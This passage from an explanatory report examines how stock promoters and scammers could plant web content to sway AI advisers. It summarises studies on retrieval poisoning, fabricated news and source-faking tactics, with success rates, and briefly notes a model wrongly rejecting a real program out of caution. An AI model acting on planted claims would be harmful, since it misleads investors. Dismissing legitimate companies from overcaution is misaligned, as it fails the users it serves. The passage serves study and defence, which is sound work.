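A company that pays by the month would spend 20,000 to 30,000 yuan each month. Three months at the higher rate would cost about $13,000, while Galena paid Lidingo $60,000 for the same period. The services differ, and the lower price may mean that the product doesn't do much. But the promoter in the earlier example made $250,000 before costs, so a bill of this size would deter few promoters.

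The vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask AI about a company's earnings will see the tailored version, but they probably can't verify this. They can't see investors' conversations with ChatGPT or DeepSeek, so they don't know who asked, how they worded the question or what answer they got. A vendor can ask the chatbots its own questions and count the favorable answers, but it chooses those questions, and they may differ from the ones investors ask.

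Research on consumer brands gives another reason for doubt. In a study covered by Communicate, researchers repeatedly asked AI systems to recommend products and put the chance of getting the same list of brands twice from ChatGPT or Google's AI at less than one in 100. Even each system's three most frequently named brands appeared, on average, in only 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's.

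These figures don't disprove the vendors' guarantee. A question about one company's earnings will nearly always produce an answer about that company, so the vendor only has to influence what the answer says, which may be easier than getting an unfamiliar brand onto a list. But when answers vary this much, a few favorable screenshots are very weak evidence, and a serious test would require asking each question many times.

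If the guarantee were even partly true, it would matter most in the days around an earnings release, when many investors are asking about the same company. Writers of deceptive articles on Seeking Alpha seem to have favored the same period. The company's motive could be an upcoming share sale or insiders' plans to sell, as at Galena, or vanity about the share price.

Companies can do much of this work openly. Euronext, which runs stock exchanges in Europe, advises investor-relations staff to ask the main chatbots investors' usual questions, note which sources the answers cite, correct mistakes at the source and repeat this every quarter. It tells them to use only accurate, published information and warns that planting misleading or selectively disclosed information would be a fair-disclosure problem under the Market Abuse Regulation, the European law against insider dealing and market manipulation.

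Euronext has a commercial interest here, because it sells a toolkit that includes this audit. Its method, like the Chinese vendors', starts with a survey of what AI systems already tell investors, and in both the remedy for an unwelcome answer is to publish more. They differ in what the company publishes and whether readers can tell who is behind it. A company that corrects an outdated revenue figure on its own website gives an AI adviser better information. But it would be doing what Galena did if it secretly paid for apparently independent articles, even if they contained the same correct figure.

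### Forum spam and fake shops

Outside finance, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and longevity, have accused companies that sell hormone therapy and peptides of secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their claims. Peptides are short chains of amino acids that some people take as unapproved drugs. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators banned new posts on both subjects. The moderators also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts, so it is hard to know how much of the trouble came from marketers targeting chatbots. The ban also doesn't show that any chatbot's answers changed.

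Better data is available on fake shops. In November 2026 the company Podqi published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity covering 151 brands. It collected 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). The questions were ordinary, such as where to buy a brand or whether it ships abroad. A site counted as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, posed as a defunct one or sold knockoffs. Perplexity included a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%.

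An answer can name a site without endorsing it, so Podqi also recorded how the chatbots presented these shops. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 57% of the answers containing a risky site recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. A mention rate for a promoted stock would need the same breakdown, because an answer warning that the stock is a likely scam would also count as a mention.

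Smaller brands seemed to fare worst in Podqi's test, perhaps because fake pages about them compete with less genuine information. The test doesn't show that anyone built the fake shops to target chatbots. Many scammers already design such shops to rank well in search engines, and an assistant that relies on those engines could find the same pages.

AI answers can also harm users directly by linking to fraudulent sites. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found that ChatGPT's shopping results included links to clones of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. TechSpot reports that the cloned sites took orders, delivered nothing and stole customers' payment details. The security company Netcraft published one case in which Perplexity's top result for a Wells Fargo login page was a site set up to steal passwords. Techlicious cautions that Netcraft's wider test may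 not have used a live chatbot able to check its links, so we cannot infer from the Wells Fargo case how common such errors are.

In all these cases the seller or thief profits from each customer separately, so a site that deceives three shoppers a week may be worth running. A stock promoter, however, needs enough people to buy the same security within a limited time, so an error rate that would be serious for shoppers might still be too low to move a price.

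### A forged takeover bid that used ChatGPT

One recent market fraud involved a chatbot, though not as an adviser. On 10 November 2026, a London court gave Christopher Woolcott a suspended two-year prison sentence for faking a £154 million takeover bid for Touchstone Exploration, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026). Touchstone is an oil and gas company whose shares trade in Toronto and on AIM, London's market for smaller companies.

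Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports from court that Woolcott bought almost £70,000 of Touchstone shares between May and November 2024. Posing as a private equity firm, he then offered to buy the company for about twice its market value. He admitted using ChatGPT for document templates and guidance. His forgeries included a letter from HSBC stating that the bidder had the money. He also met Touchstone's chief executive at a London hotel under another false name and urged the board to announce the bid.

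Woolcott was trying to deceive people. He wanted the board to publish the news, and he joined an online group of Touchstone investors, intending to leak it there. The chief executive thought the offer too good to be true, and the board never announced it. Woolcott would have gained about £70,000 if the scheme had worked. ChatGPT helped him produce documents, but he still needed somebody whom investors trusted to pass on the story. Planting content for AI advisers is an attempt to avoid this problem, because investors may trust the adviser itself.

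### Why no known case is weak evidence

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor, regulator or researcher appears to have publicly shown that someone pumped a stock through AI advisers. The Caixin report comes closest, describing companies that tried to influence AI answers, but it gives no evidence that investors bought or that prices moved.

Market manipulation cases can take years to reach the public. The FCA opened its investigation of Woolcott in March 2025, and he pleaded guilty in September 2026, according to the FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*. The SEC charged Galena more than five years after its promotion began. In China, 何, 高 and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, counted 211 published penalty decisions for market manipulation between 2016 and 2025. Those decisions cannot include any scheme that began after the GEO trade became widely known in 2026.

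A scheme run through AI advisers would also be harder to notice. Anyone could read the paid articles about Galena, but an AI answer normally appears to one person, may differ the next time someone asks, and leaves no public copy. The promoter can delete the planted page after selling. To reconstruct what happened, investigators might need the AI company's records of which pages its assistant retrieved.

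Prosecutors might win a case without mentioning AI advisers. Promoters usually combine several channels, and a regulator that can prove a fraud from emails and trading records has little need to find out how many buyers came from a chatbot. Some existing cases could therefore include planted content that nobody looked for.

The more likely a case would be to have surfaced by now, the more reassuring it is that none has. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that such schemes are under way, and that if they are, there is a 10% chance that one would already be public. Finding none should lower their estimate only to 47%. If the chance of discovery were 80%, it should lower their estimate to 17%. These inputs are invented, but given the delays in past cases, the lower chance of discovery seems more realistic.

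Another, simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that promoters may not think the method is worth the trouble while group chats and social media still work.

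## How planted text gets retrieved

An AI adviser can repeat a planted claim about a stock only if one of its searches returns the claim. Getting planted text retrieved was much easier in the best-known early experiment on retrieval poisoning than it is on the open web, so the experiment's high success rate is a poor guide to a stock promoter's chances.

### Two conditions for a planted text

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the system selects the text for the question the attacker cares about. The generation condition is that the text leads the model to the answer the attacker wants. The two can conflict, because a text that merely repeated the question would match it very closely but give the model no answer.

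The researchers attacked systems that answer questions from a store of documents. In one test, they added five planted texts per targeted question to a store of nearly 2.7 million. The model then gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of those questions. They mention that such an attack could be used to spread a false report that a company faces bankruptcy.

The 97% figure holds only if the attacker can put texts into the store. Zou and colleagues defended this assumption by noting that anyone can edit Wikipedia or post fake news, and that an insider could tamper with a company's private documents. Once a text is in the store, the system compares it with every question, and a close match is enough to get it selected.

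A promoter who publishes a page on the open web depends on a search engine to put it among the pages an assistant chooses from. The search engine has to discover the page and rank it above competing pages, because an assistant typically takes only the top results of each search, according to *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026).

### Pages that keep coming back

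In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a test that included the retrieval step. They used 176 questions in 11 clusters, each containing many wordings of one to three basic questions, on topics such as antivirus software, canceling an internet contract and choosing a cryptocurrency. Three open deep-research systems answered all of them: STORM; Co-STORM, a variant in which several AI agents hold a discussion; and OmniThink, which builds a map of the topic as it searches. All three used Google's results, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, wrote the reports.

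User-generated content made up between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. For an attacker, though, the overall share matters less than whether the same page keeps appearing when people word their questions differently. The researchers call this recurrence:

recurrence of a page = questions for which the system retrieves the page ÷ all questions in the cluster

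Suppose ten investors each ask, in their own words, which small battery makers are worth buying. If the assistant retrieves the same forum thread for six of them, that thread's recurrence is 60%. The assistant might retrieve a second thread for five of the ten, but if four of those five also got the first thread, planting text in both would reach only seven investors.

In the study, OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for all 11 questions in its cluster, a recurrence of 100%. In at least 10 of the 11 clusters, each system retrieved some page of user-generated content for two or more questions. Recurrence doesn't account for rank, so a page can appear for every question but rank so low in the results that the model doesn't use it.

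The researchers then simulated an attack without posting anything online. Their software intercepted each system's search results. If the results included a chosen page, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product to the page's snippet. Otherwise it left the results unchanged, so the attack could succeed only when a real search had returned the page.

This test is much fairer than adding texts to a store, but it still helps the attacker in two ways. The researchers chose each page after seeing which pages the systems had retrieved for these questions, while a promoter could only estimate which pages would be retrieved. The researchers also assumed that the new text would appear in the snippet. On a real forum, a moderator might delete the comment, or the search engine might take its snippet from another part of the thread.

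### Exposure multiplied by mention

Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the system received the planted text, whether the report cited the altered page, and whether the report named the invented product. With one altered page per cluster, they got these results:

| System | Exposure rate | Cited the page, if exposed | Mention rate, if exposed | Mention rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
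| STORM | 76.2% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate among exposed runs. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 is 0.307, or about 31%. The researchers counted citations separately because a report can cite the altered page without naming the product. Co-STORM always cited the page when it received it, but named the product in only about half of those reports.

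This multiplication works only because the products were invented. Assistants might name a real company's stock in some answers without any planted text, so a researcher testing a real stock would need to measure how often they named it before the promotion and count only the increase.

Altering three pages instead of one raised OmniThink's exposure rate from 57.4% to 78.7%, but Co-STORM's only from 60.6% to 66.1%. Overlap could explain the difference, as with the second battery thread, because extra pages raise the rate only when they are retrieved for questions where the first page wasn't.

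In a separate test, the systems received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. These words made up less than 4% of everything the systems retrieved, yet the overall mention rate was still between 18% and 31%.

The rates fell further when the questions were more varied. In a test on medical supplements, the researchers adapted 460 questions about many compounds from forum posts and ran them through Co-STORM. The exposure rate was 21.5%, and 10% of the reports recommended an invented compound. Investors ask about many industries, risks and time periods, so their questions probably resemble these 460 more than a set of rewordings. A promoter who planted text on one page should therefore expect an exposure rate well below 60%, even with these fairly simple systems.

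### The invented coin

The cryptocurrency cluster is the closest of the 11 to stock promotion. It contained 22 wordings of two questions: what crypto to buy, and which cryptocurrency is the best investment. Few pages of user-generated content recurred, with one for Co-STORM and three each for STORM and OmniThink. For questions about canceling an internet contract, Co-STORM had 20, STORM had 48 and OmniThink had 8.

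Even when the systems received the planted text, they seldom named the invented coin. Co-STORM named it in 30% of runs exposed to the text, OmniThink in 22% and STORM in none. One Co-STORM report mentioned the coin after Bitcoin, Ethereum and other established names, as a newer option for protecting savings from inflation. The same systems named an unknown roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of exposed runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may be more skeptical of an unknown cryptocurrency than of an unknown roadside-assistance company.

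There were therefore fewer pages on which to plant text about an invented coin, and a model that read the text was less likely to mention the coin. The cluster had only 22 questions, so these percentages would have changed noticeably if a few reports had turned out differently. The result may also understate the risk for stocks, because a model can check that a small listed company exists, while the coin had no price, exchange listing or history.

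### What the commercial systems cite

The researchers put the same 176 questions to the commercial deep-research agents from Google and OpenAI, without planting anything. User-generated content accounted for 623 of the 5,157 citations in Gemini's reports (12.1%) and 3 of the 748 in OpenAI's (0.4%).

The researchers couldn't test the attack on either system. The searches run on the companies' own servers, where outsiders can't alter the results. A full test would therefore have required posting false recommendations on the live web, which they considered unethical because real people might read them.

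The 12.1% and 0.4% measure only what the reports cited, not how often an attack succeeds, and a system may retrieve and use pages that it doesn't cite. The gap between the two companies could come from their searches, from how they choose among the results, or from their rules about citing sources. The attack results come only from the three open systems, although 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described the study as evidence about the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

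Other research supports part of the contrast. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that OpenAI's search drew 27.3% of its sources from encyclopedias and reference works, compared with about 10% for Google's, which returned more community content. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) also found that OpenAI's models relied less on forums and social media than other search tools.

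But products from the same company can differ in which sites they cite. *User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026) used a marketing company's index of AI answers that named or cited large companies in the S&P 500. Video and community sites received a median of 21% of citations in Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and AI Mode (its chat-style search). The share ranged from 0.6% to 9.2% across ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, which is also a Google product.

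ChatGPT may never retrieve a page that keeps appearing in Google's results. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) repeatedly sent 651 questions about home internet service to a small OpenAI model with web search, as a stand-in for ChatGPT. Of the pages the model retrieved, 97% were not in Google's top 50 results for the search queries it wrote. Zhang and colleagues measured how often pages recur in Google's results, so their figures may not apply to ChatGPT.

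In the same experiment, all 22,315 pages the model cited came from its own searches. It retrieved an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It wrote new searches each time it answered a question, and when it answered the same question twice in one day, only 15% of the pages cited in either answer appeared in both.

The variation in which pages get cited partly averages out over time. Chen and Koudas also collected daily answers from three AI search systems for 90 days, and found that pages cited often on even-numbered days were usually cited often on odd-numbered days too. A planted page could therefore be absent from many answers and still reach a steady share of investors. How often pages were cited changed over the following weeks, though, which would matter to a promoter who needed months to sell.

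### Sources for questions about stocks

Most figures on which sources AI systems cite for stock questions come from marketing companies. BrightEdge's *Finance AI Citations* found that, for questions about share prices and ticker symbols, financial data and news sites supplied 72% of ChatGPT's citations, 50% of AI Mode's and 47% of AI Overviews'. If these figures are right, a forum post would have little chance of appearing in ChatGPT's answer to a simple share price question.

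It is unclear when BrightEdge collected these numbers, because its page is dated January 2025, before Google released AI Mode. Its shares for finance as a whole add up to more than 200% for AI Overviews, so the categories must overlap. The search consultant Aleyda Solis puts social and community sites at 47.6% of the top finance sources in AI Mode, while BrightEdge emphasizes trading platforms there. The two may have studied different kinds of questions, since Solis's advice to finance companies concerns fees, interest rates and eligibility.

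The larger problem is that neither BrightEdge nor Pagadala reports separate figures for questions about which stocks to buy or whether a particular company is a good investment. These are the questions useful to a promoter, who doesn't need to change the current share price an assistant reports. Answers to them could cite more opinion and less data. In Zhang and colleagues' cryptocurrency cluster, for example, the page that carried the planted text in one Co-STORM report was a blog post.

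An assistant may also fail to use good sources that exist, and a company's filings can't correct a false claim if the assistant never retrieves them. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Recurring problems included outdated information and information the models had made up.

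### How thin the coverage of small companies is

News coverage is uneven even among big companies. *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* (2026) covers 6.3 million headlines about roughly 250 large US firms from 2015 to 2025. A few firms accounted for most of the headlines, and many others appeared only occasionally.

Smaller companies get even less coverage. *Fast Numbers, Slow Language* (2026) collected more than 5,400 earnings announcements with related news. Only 85 of them, about 1.6%, came from companies in the S&P 600, an index of smaller firms, which the paper attributes to a lack of news about those firms. Social media doesn't fill the gap, as *Talking to Digital Twins* (2026) found that financial influencers' recommendations favored large technology firms and that 14.2% of the stocks in its sample received no posts at all.

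Companies in the S&P 600 are still much larger than most of the over-the-counter companies that promoters favor, so these figures probably understate the problem.

### Live tests with little or no competition

Two studies from October 2026 tested what happens when a planted page has few competitors. Both published harmless false content on the live web, and neither involved securities.

For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) posted 27 articles on public platforms and questioned ten commercial AI assistants about them for a week. The articles covered an invented concept, an opinion on a subject already discussed online, and an invented product. Each article contained distinctive details, so the researchers could tell when an answer used it. The last two columns count only answers from the day an assistant first cited one of the articles onward.

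| Subject | Assistants that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

Across all answers that week, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The researchers suspect that existing material crowded out the opinion and product articles, though the three subjects also differed in other ways. The product result is much weaker than state television's demonstration with the invented wristband. A recommended stock also competes with real alternatives, so the product row is probably the better comparison for stock recommendations.

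Liu and colleagues also found that where a post was published mattered a great deal. Forty posts on a blog they hosted themselves received no citations within a week.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied data voids, search terms that return little or no reliable information. They created 56 false topics and published one page about each. They put some pages on an established website, some on new sites they submitted to Google, and some on new sites they left for search engines to discover. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about each topic.

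The planted page appeared in 31% of all answers, and in 42% when it was on an established or submitted site. Those sites held 41 of the 56 pages, and 42% of 41 and 31% of 56 are both about 17. If the researchers asked about each topic equally often, the 15 pages on other sites therefore appeared in almost no answers, so having no competition did not help pages that search engines had not found.

Delays in search systems can also help a promoter. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles on day 11 of their test, but some assistants kept citing them until the test ended on day 15, possibly from stored copies. An investor could therefore receive a planted claim, with a dead link, after the promoter had removed it.

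### Asking about a company by name

These experiments suggest that a little-known stock is an easier target when the investor already knows its name. If the investor's question includes the name, the AI adviser searches for it, and the shortage of genuine pages helps the promoter. The company is not a complete data void, because it has filings and a share price. But there might be no other page that confirms or contradicts a specific claim, such as a large contract that the company will supposedly announce next month.

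Research on brands has found a similar pattern. Chen and Koudas asked a second set of questions, about specialized business software, and found that the OpenAI model contained information about few of the vendors. The odds that an answer named a vendor were about 40 times higher if it cited an independent page that named the vendor. For the large internet providers, the odds were only about four times higher, partly because the model often named those companies from memory. *Navigating the Shift*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, found that AI systems also drew on a somewhat narrower set of websites for less familiar brands.

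When an investor asks a broad question, the model may add company names from its training data to its searches, which makes pages about an obscure company less likely to appear. In the home internet study, the OpenAI model added a brand that the user had not mentioned to 28% of its searches. If an assistant does the same for a question about battery stocks, the results will mostly be about the battery makers it named.

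Broad questions could still be worth more to a promoter because more people ask them. Suppose 300 investors ask about a tiny mining company by name and 100,000 ask which mining stocks to buy. With an exposure rate of 60%, the planted text reaches 180 of the first group. It needs an exposure rate of only 0.18% to reach as many of the second. But a page that never ranks among the top results might not achieve even that rate.

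A promoter could also get more people to ask about a company by name. Guerra and colleagues assume that the user has already heard the unfamiliar term somewhere else, perhaps in a group chat, and asks an assistant about it. Similarly, a cautious investor who receives a promoter's tip might ask an AI adviser whether the company is legitimate. Planted pages would then face little competition, and the investor could take the answer as independent confirmation of the tip. The planted content would support an ordinary pump-and-dump, and the promoter would not need it to appear in answers to broad questions.

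## When a model accepts and repeats a planted claim

A model may not use a planted page even after a search returns it. In recent experiments, language models usually changed their forecasts to match a fabricated news article, but they were much less likely to recommend an unfamiliar product. A stock promoter may need an AI adviser both to accept the planted news and to recommend that stock over others.

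The model can check a claim only against the other retrieved passages and what it learned in training. Training helps little with an event that supposedly happened last week, because a false report and a true one would both be new to the model.

### Fabricated news and small models

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested AI forecasters, which read the news and estimate how likely an event is. It used 500 questions with known outcomes from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting. One asked whether Tether, the company behind a widely used cryptocurrency, would become insolvent in 2025. The forecasters searched a collection of 17.4 million news articles, but they could see only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date, so they couldn't look up the answer.

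Each forecaster wrote search queries, retrieved 20 articles and summarized the most relevant ones. It then made five forecasts and reported the median. Two of the three forecasters ran on Qwen2.5-7B and the third on Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, both small, open models that were already old in 2026. One of the Qwen forecasters also had instructions to consider how rarely such events happen and to be skeptical of speculative reports.

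The researchers had a small model write fake articles of 350 to 500 words and added them to the archive. An attack succeeded if it moved a forecast across the 50% line to the attacker's side. In a test on the plainer Qwen forecaster that always pushed toward "yes", one fake article per question moved 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% across the line, and ten articles moved 89%.

In another test, the fake articles always argued against the forecaster's original answer. Five articles moved 69% of forecasts by the plainer Qwen forecaster and 73% by the more skeptical one. The Hermes forecaster took only the "yes" test, where five articles moved 76% of its forecasts.

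Some forecasts would have changed sides without the fake articles. The plainer Qwen forecaster changed sides on 12% of questions when it was run a second time, and adding five neutral articles about the topic moved 17% to 32% of forecasts, depending on the forecaster and the direction. After subtracting the effect of the neutral articles, Lu and Zhang attributed 41 to 54 percentage points to the five fake ones. They had no control with a single neutral article, so the 56% still includes some of this ordinary movement.

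They also measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.04, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.81. When five fake articles argued against its original answers, the more skeptical forecaster's score worsened from 0.184 to 0.372. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Neutral articles alone raised the forecaster's score to 0.227, an increase nearly a quarter as large as the one from the fake articles.

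But the forecasters were poor to begin with. Only 15% of the events happened, so answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127. Prediction-market prices scored 0.074. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a good forecaster would be as easy to sway. The Brier score can also hide manipulation. When the fake articles all pushed toward "no", the skeptical forecaster's score improved slightly, to 0.177, because "no" was usually the right answer.

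### Newer models also follow fake news

In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (November 2026), Zhang and Stadie tested the same idea on five much newer models. They used 308 prediction-market questions and 183 questions about stocks, such as how much a share price would change over the next five days. For each question, another model wrote one article about an invented event. The stock articles contained no price forecast, so the tested models had to infer how the event would affect the price.

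The researchers put the fake article first among five passages and counted the forecasts that switched from opposing the article to agreeing with it.

| Model | Reversals, stock questions | Reversals, prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% | 74% |

The overall figures were 82% for stocks, excluding Claude and Grok, and 74% for prediction markets. Simply rerunning the stock forecasts reversed 17% of them. The researchers also put a genuine news article in the same position. It changed the decision a reader would take from the forecast in 22% of stock runs, compared with 64% for the fake article, so the models weren't just reacting to any new text.

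These newer models did no better than Lu and Zhang's small ones. The percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because Zhang and Stadie made sure the model read the article, while Lu and Zhang's forecasters had to find it.

Zhang and Stadie ran a separate test in which the systems had to find the article in an archive of a few thousand passages. A forecaster that searched once retrieved it in 17% of runs. Zhang and Stadie also used published descriptions to rebuild two leading forecasting systems, one from the hedge fund Bridgewater and one from xAI. These systems run many searches per question and retrieved the article in 88% and 90% of runs. They reversed 33% and 41% of the stock forecasts that had opposed the article. The single-search forecaster also reversed 33%, but most of that was ordinary variation. A fake article is easy to find in an archive this small, so these retrieval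 rates would probably be lower on the open web.

In one run, the rebuilt xAI system first predicted that Disney shares would rise 1.4% in five days. After its searches returned a fabricated report of a $2.5 billion fine from a US regulator, it predicted a fall of 2.4%.

In the main stock test, adding the fake article barely changed the models' average accuracy at predicting the direction, which went from 48% to 52%. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The fake articles were right about half the time, so the gains and losses canceled out, and a developer who checked only the average would miss the effect.

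The effect was weaker for longer forecasts. On a separate set of ForecastBench stock questions, the fake article reversed 72% of seven-day forecasts and 54% of 30-day forecasts. That would suit a trader who plans to sell within days better than one who needs months.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Zhang and Stadie also showed four of the models each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fake articles but also 46% of the genuine ones, so an adviser that discarded everything it flagged would lose almost half of its real news.

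The models did better when told that exactly one of five passages was fake, picking the right one 94% of the time. AI advisers don't get that hint in practice, and the models rarely questioned the invented event without it. In the single-search test, they cited the event as a reason for the forecast in 95% of their written explanations and questioned whether it had happened in only 6%.

The Bridgewater system has a supervisor model that reviews the forecasts of ten other models. In 29% of runs, the supervisor flagged that the event came from a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the average forecast only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

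The researchers' instructions may explain some of this. They warned the models that the evidence might be unreliable, but also told them never to refuse to give a number. An ordinary adviser can say that it found one unconfirmed report and would wait for more. The reversal rates may therefore overstate how often a chat assistant would repeat the same claim without a warning.

### Recommending an unfamiliar product

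Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models 44 requests for products or services in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the top ten search results with false content promoting a chosen brand, and counted how often the final answer recommended that brand.

The attack success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and averaged 13.4%. The average combines six kinds of attack, some of which, such as text hidden in a page's code, almost always failed. The most effective attack used a source that looked authoritative and two other pages that cited it. It succeeded 37% of the time on average and 75% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

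Larger models did better in each of the four families where the researchers tested more than one size.

| Family | Smaller model | Success rate | Larger model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% |
| GPT | 5.4-nano | 6.4% | 5.4-mini | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | 20.1% | V4-Pro | 9.1% |
| Gemini | 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 3.1 Pro | 21.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the false pages as possibly part of a coordinated campaign and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on its training data.

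If so, a model should be easier to fool on subjects it knows little about, and a second test fits that explanation. The researchers asked about add-ons that give AI agents new abilities, such as managing email or trading. When three false sources promoted an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases, the newer GPT-5.5 in 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

But Claude's caution also led it to reject OpenClaw, a real agent program, or the idea of installing add-ons for it, in 8 of 10 cases with no false content. An adviser that treats unfamiliar names this way would resist a promoter's planted claims but might also dismiss an honest small company.

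Prior knowledge can therefore help a model reject an invented brand, and it may also explain the skepticism toward the invented cryptocurrency. It is less useful against a false claim about a real company. A model's training data may include a lot about Disney, but it won't show whether a regulator fined the company yesterday.

### Repetition, position and contrary evidence

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used made-up people, places and products so that models had no prior knowledge to rely on. They gave 13 older open models two conflicting claims, each from a different source, and measured which one each model favored. Most models favored government sources over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media users.

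Repetition reversed the models' preference for government sources. When a social media claim appeared twice and the government's version once, all 13 models favored the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same account. When a single copy listed two accounts as its sources, the models still favored the government. Repeating the text therefore influenced them far more than listing a second source. Asking the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't remove it.

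Newer models may be less sensitive to plain repetition. Chen and colleagues found that extra copies of one source made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash. Adding sources that appeared to be independent had a much larger effect, because the model had no way to detect that one attacker had written them all. The success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three.

The forecasting studies appear to disagree about whether planting more articles helps an attacker, but they tested different conditions. Lu and Zhang's attack kept improving up to ten articles, while Zhang and Stadie found that three fake articles reversed confident forecasts no more often than one, at about 76% in both cases. Lu and Zhang's forecasters had to find the articles, so each extra one raised the chance that they would find at least one and left less room for genuine news. In Zhang and Stadie's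 test, the model already had the fake article at the top of a short list, so a second or third could add little.

The evidence on search position is also mixed. In Lu and Zhang's test, forecasts moved by 26 percentage points when the highest-ranked fake article came first in the search results, and by 8 when it came between seventh and twentieth. The top-ranked article is usually also the most relevant, so position may not explain the difference. Chen and colleagues moved the same false results up or down the list and found no significant effect on Gemini 3 Flash. Zhang and Stadie found that when two fake articles contradicted each other, the one ranked first had an advantage of about nine percentage points.

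When models read one fake article, 86% of their forecasts matched the direction the attacker wanted. When they also read a second fake article arguing the opposite, only 44% did. Their explanations mentioned the conflict 83% of the time, but none of the 614 hedged about the direction. For Texas Instruments, one model read about an invented supply deal with Apple and an invented antitrust lawsuit. It predicted a 4% rise when the deal came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit did.

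Adding a real second article made no difference, and 87% of forecasts still went the way the attacker wanted. That article didn't dispute the fake one, and the researchers didn't test a public denial by the company, so the result is little evidence of how a denial would affect forecasts.

Fake articles moved the forecasts of Lu and Zhang's forecasters by about 21 percentage points, whether the articles carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure site. This seems to conflict with the preference for official sources that Schuster and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the forecasters summarized each article before using it, and the summaries may have left out the publisher's name.

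### Unsuitable stocks and a score that misses them

An adviser can also harm an investor by recommending a real stock that is too risky for them. *Sell Me This Stock*, a 2026 conference paper, tested this with eight models acting as financial advisers in 23-turn conversations. The researchers ran each conversation twice, once with accurate market data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, the models recommended at least one unsuitable stock in 65% to 99% of turns, while a standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed.

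The attacker in this study corrupts the data that the adviser receives from its own tools, rather than planting web pages. A promoter who can only publish articles usually couldn't corrupt that data.

An earlier version, *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), gives details for seven of the models. The adviser chose from ten stocks, each with a risk score from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed the scores, so Tesla went from the riskiest rating to the safest, and changed other figures and headlines to match. They counted a turn as a failure if any stock on the adviser's list was too risky for the investor's stated tolerance.

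Wu and colleagues report failures in 65% to 93% of turns in the manipulated conversations. But the test is strict, with few stocks to choose from, and they acknowledge that the failure rate was also elevated with accurate data. The manipulation clearly raised the failure rate, though it caused only some of those failures.

The quality measure, called NDCG, rewards an adviser for putting highly rated stocks near the top of its list. Each stock has a grade, and the grade counts for less further down:

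total = grade₁ ÷ log₂(2) + grade₂ ÷ log₂(3) + grade₃ ÷ log₂(4) + …

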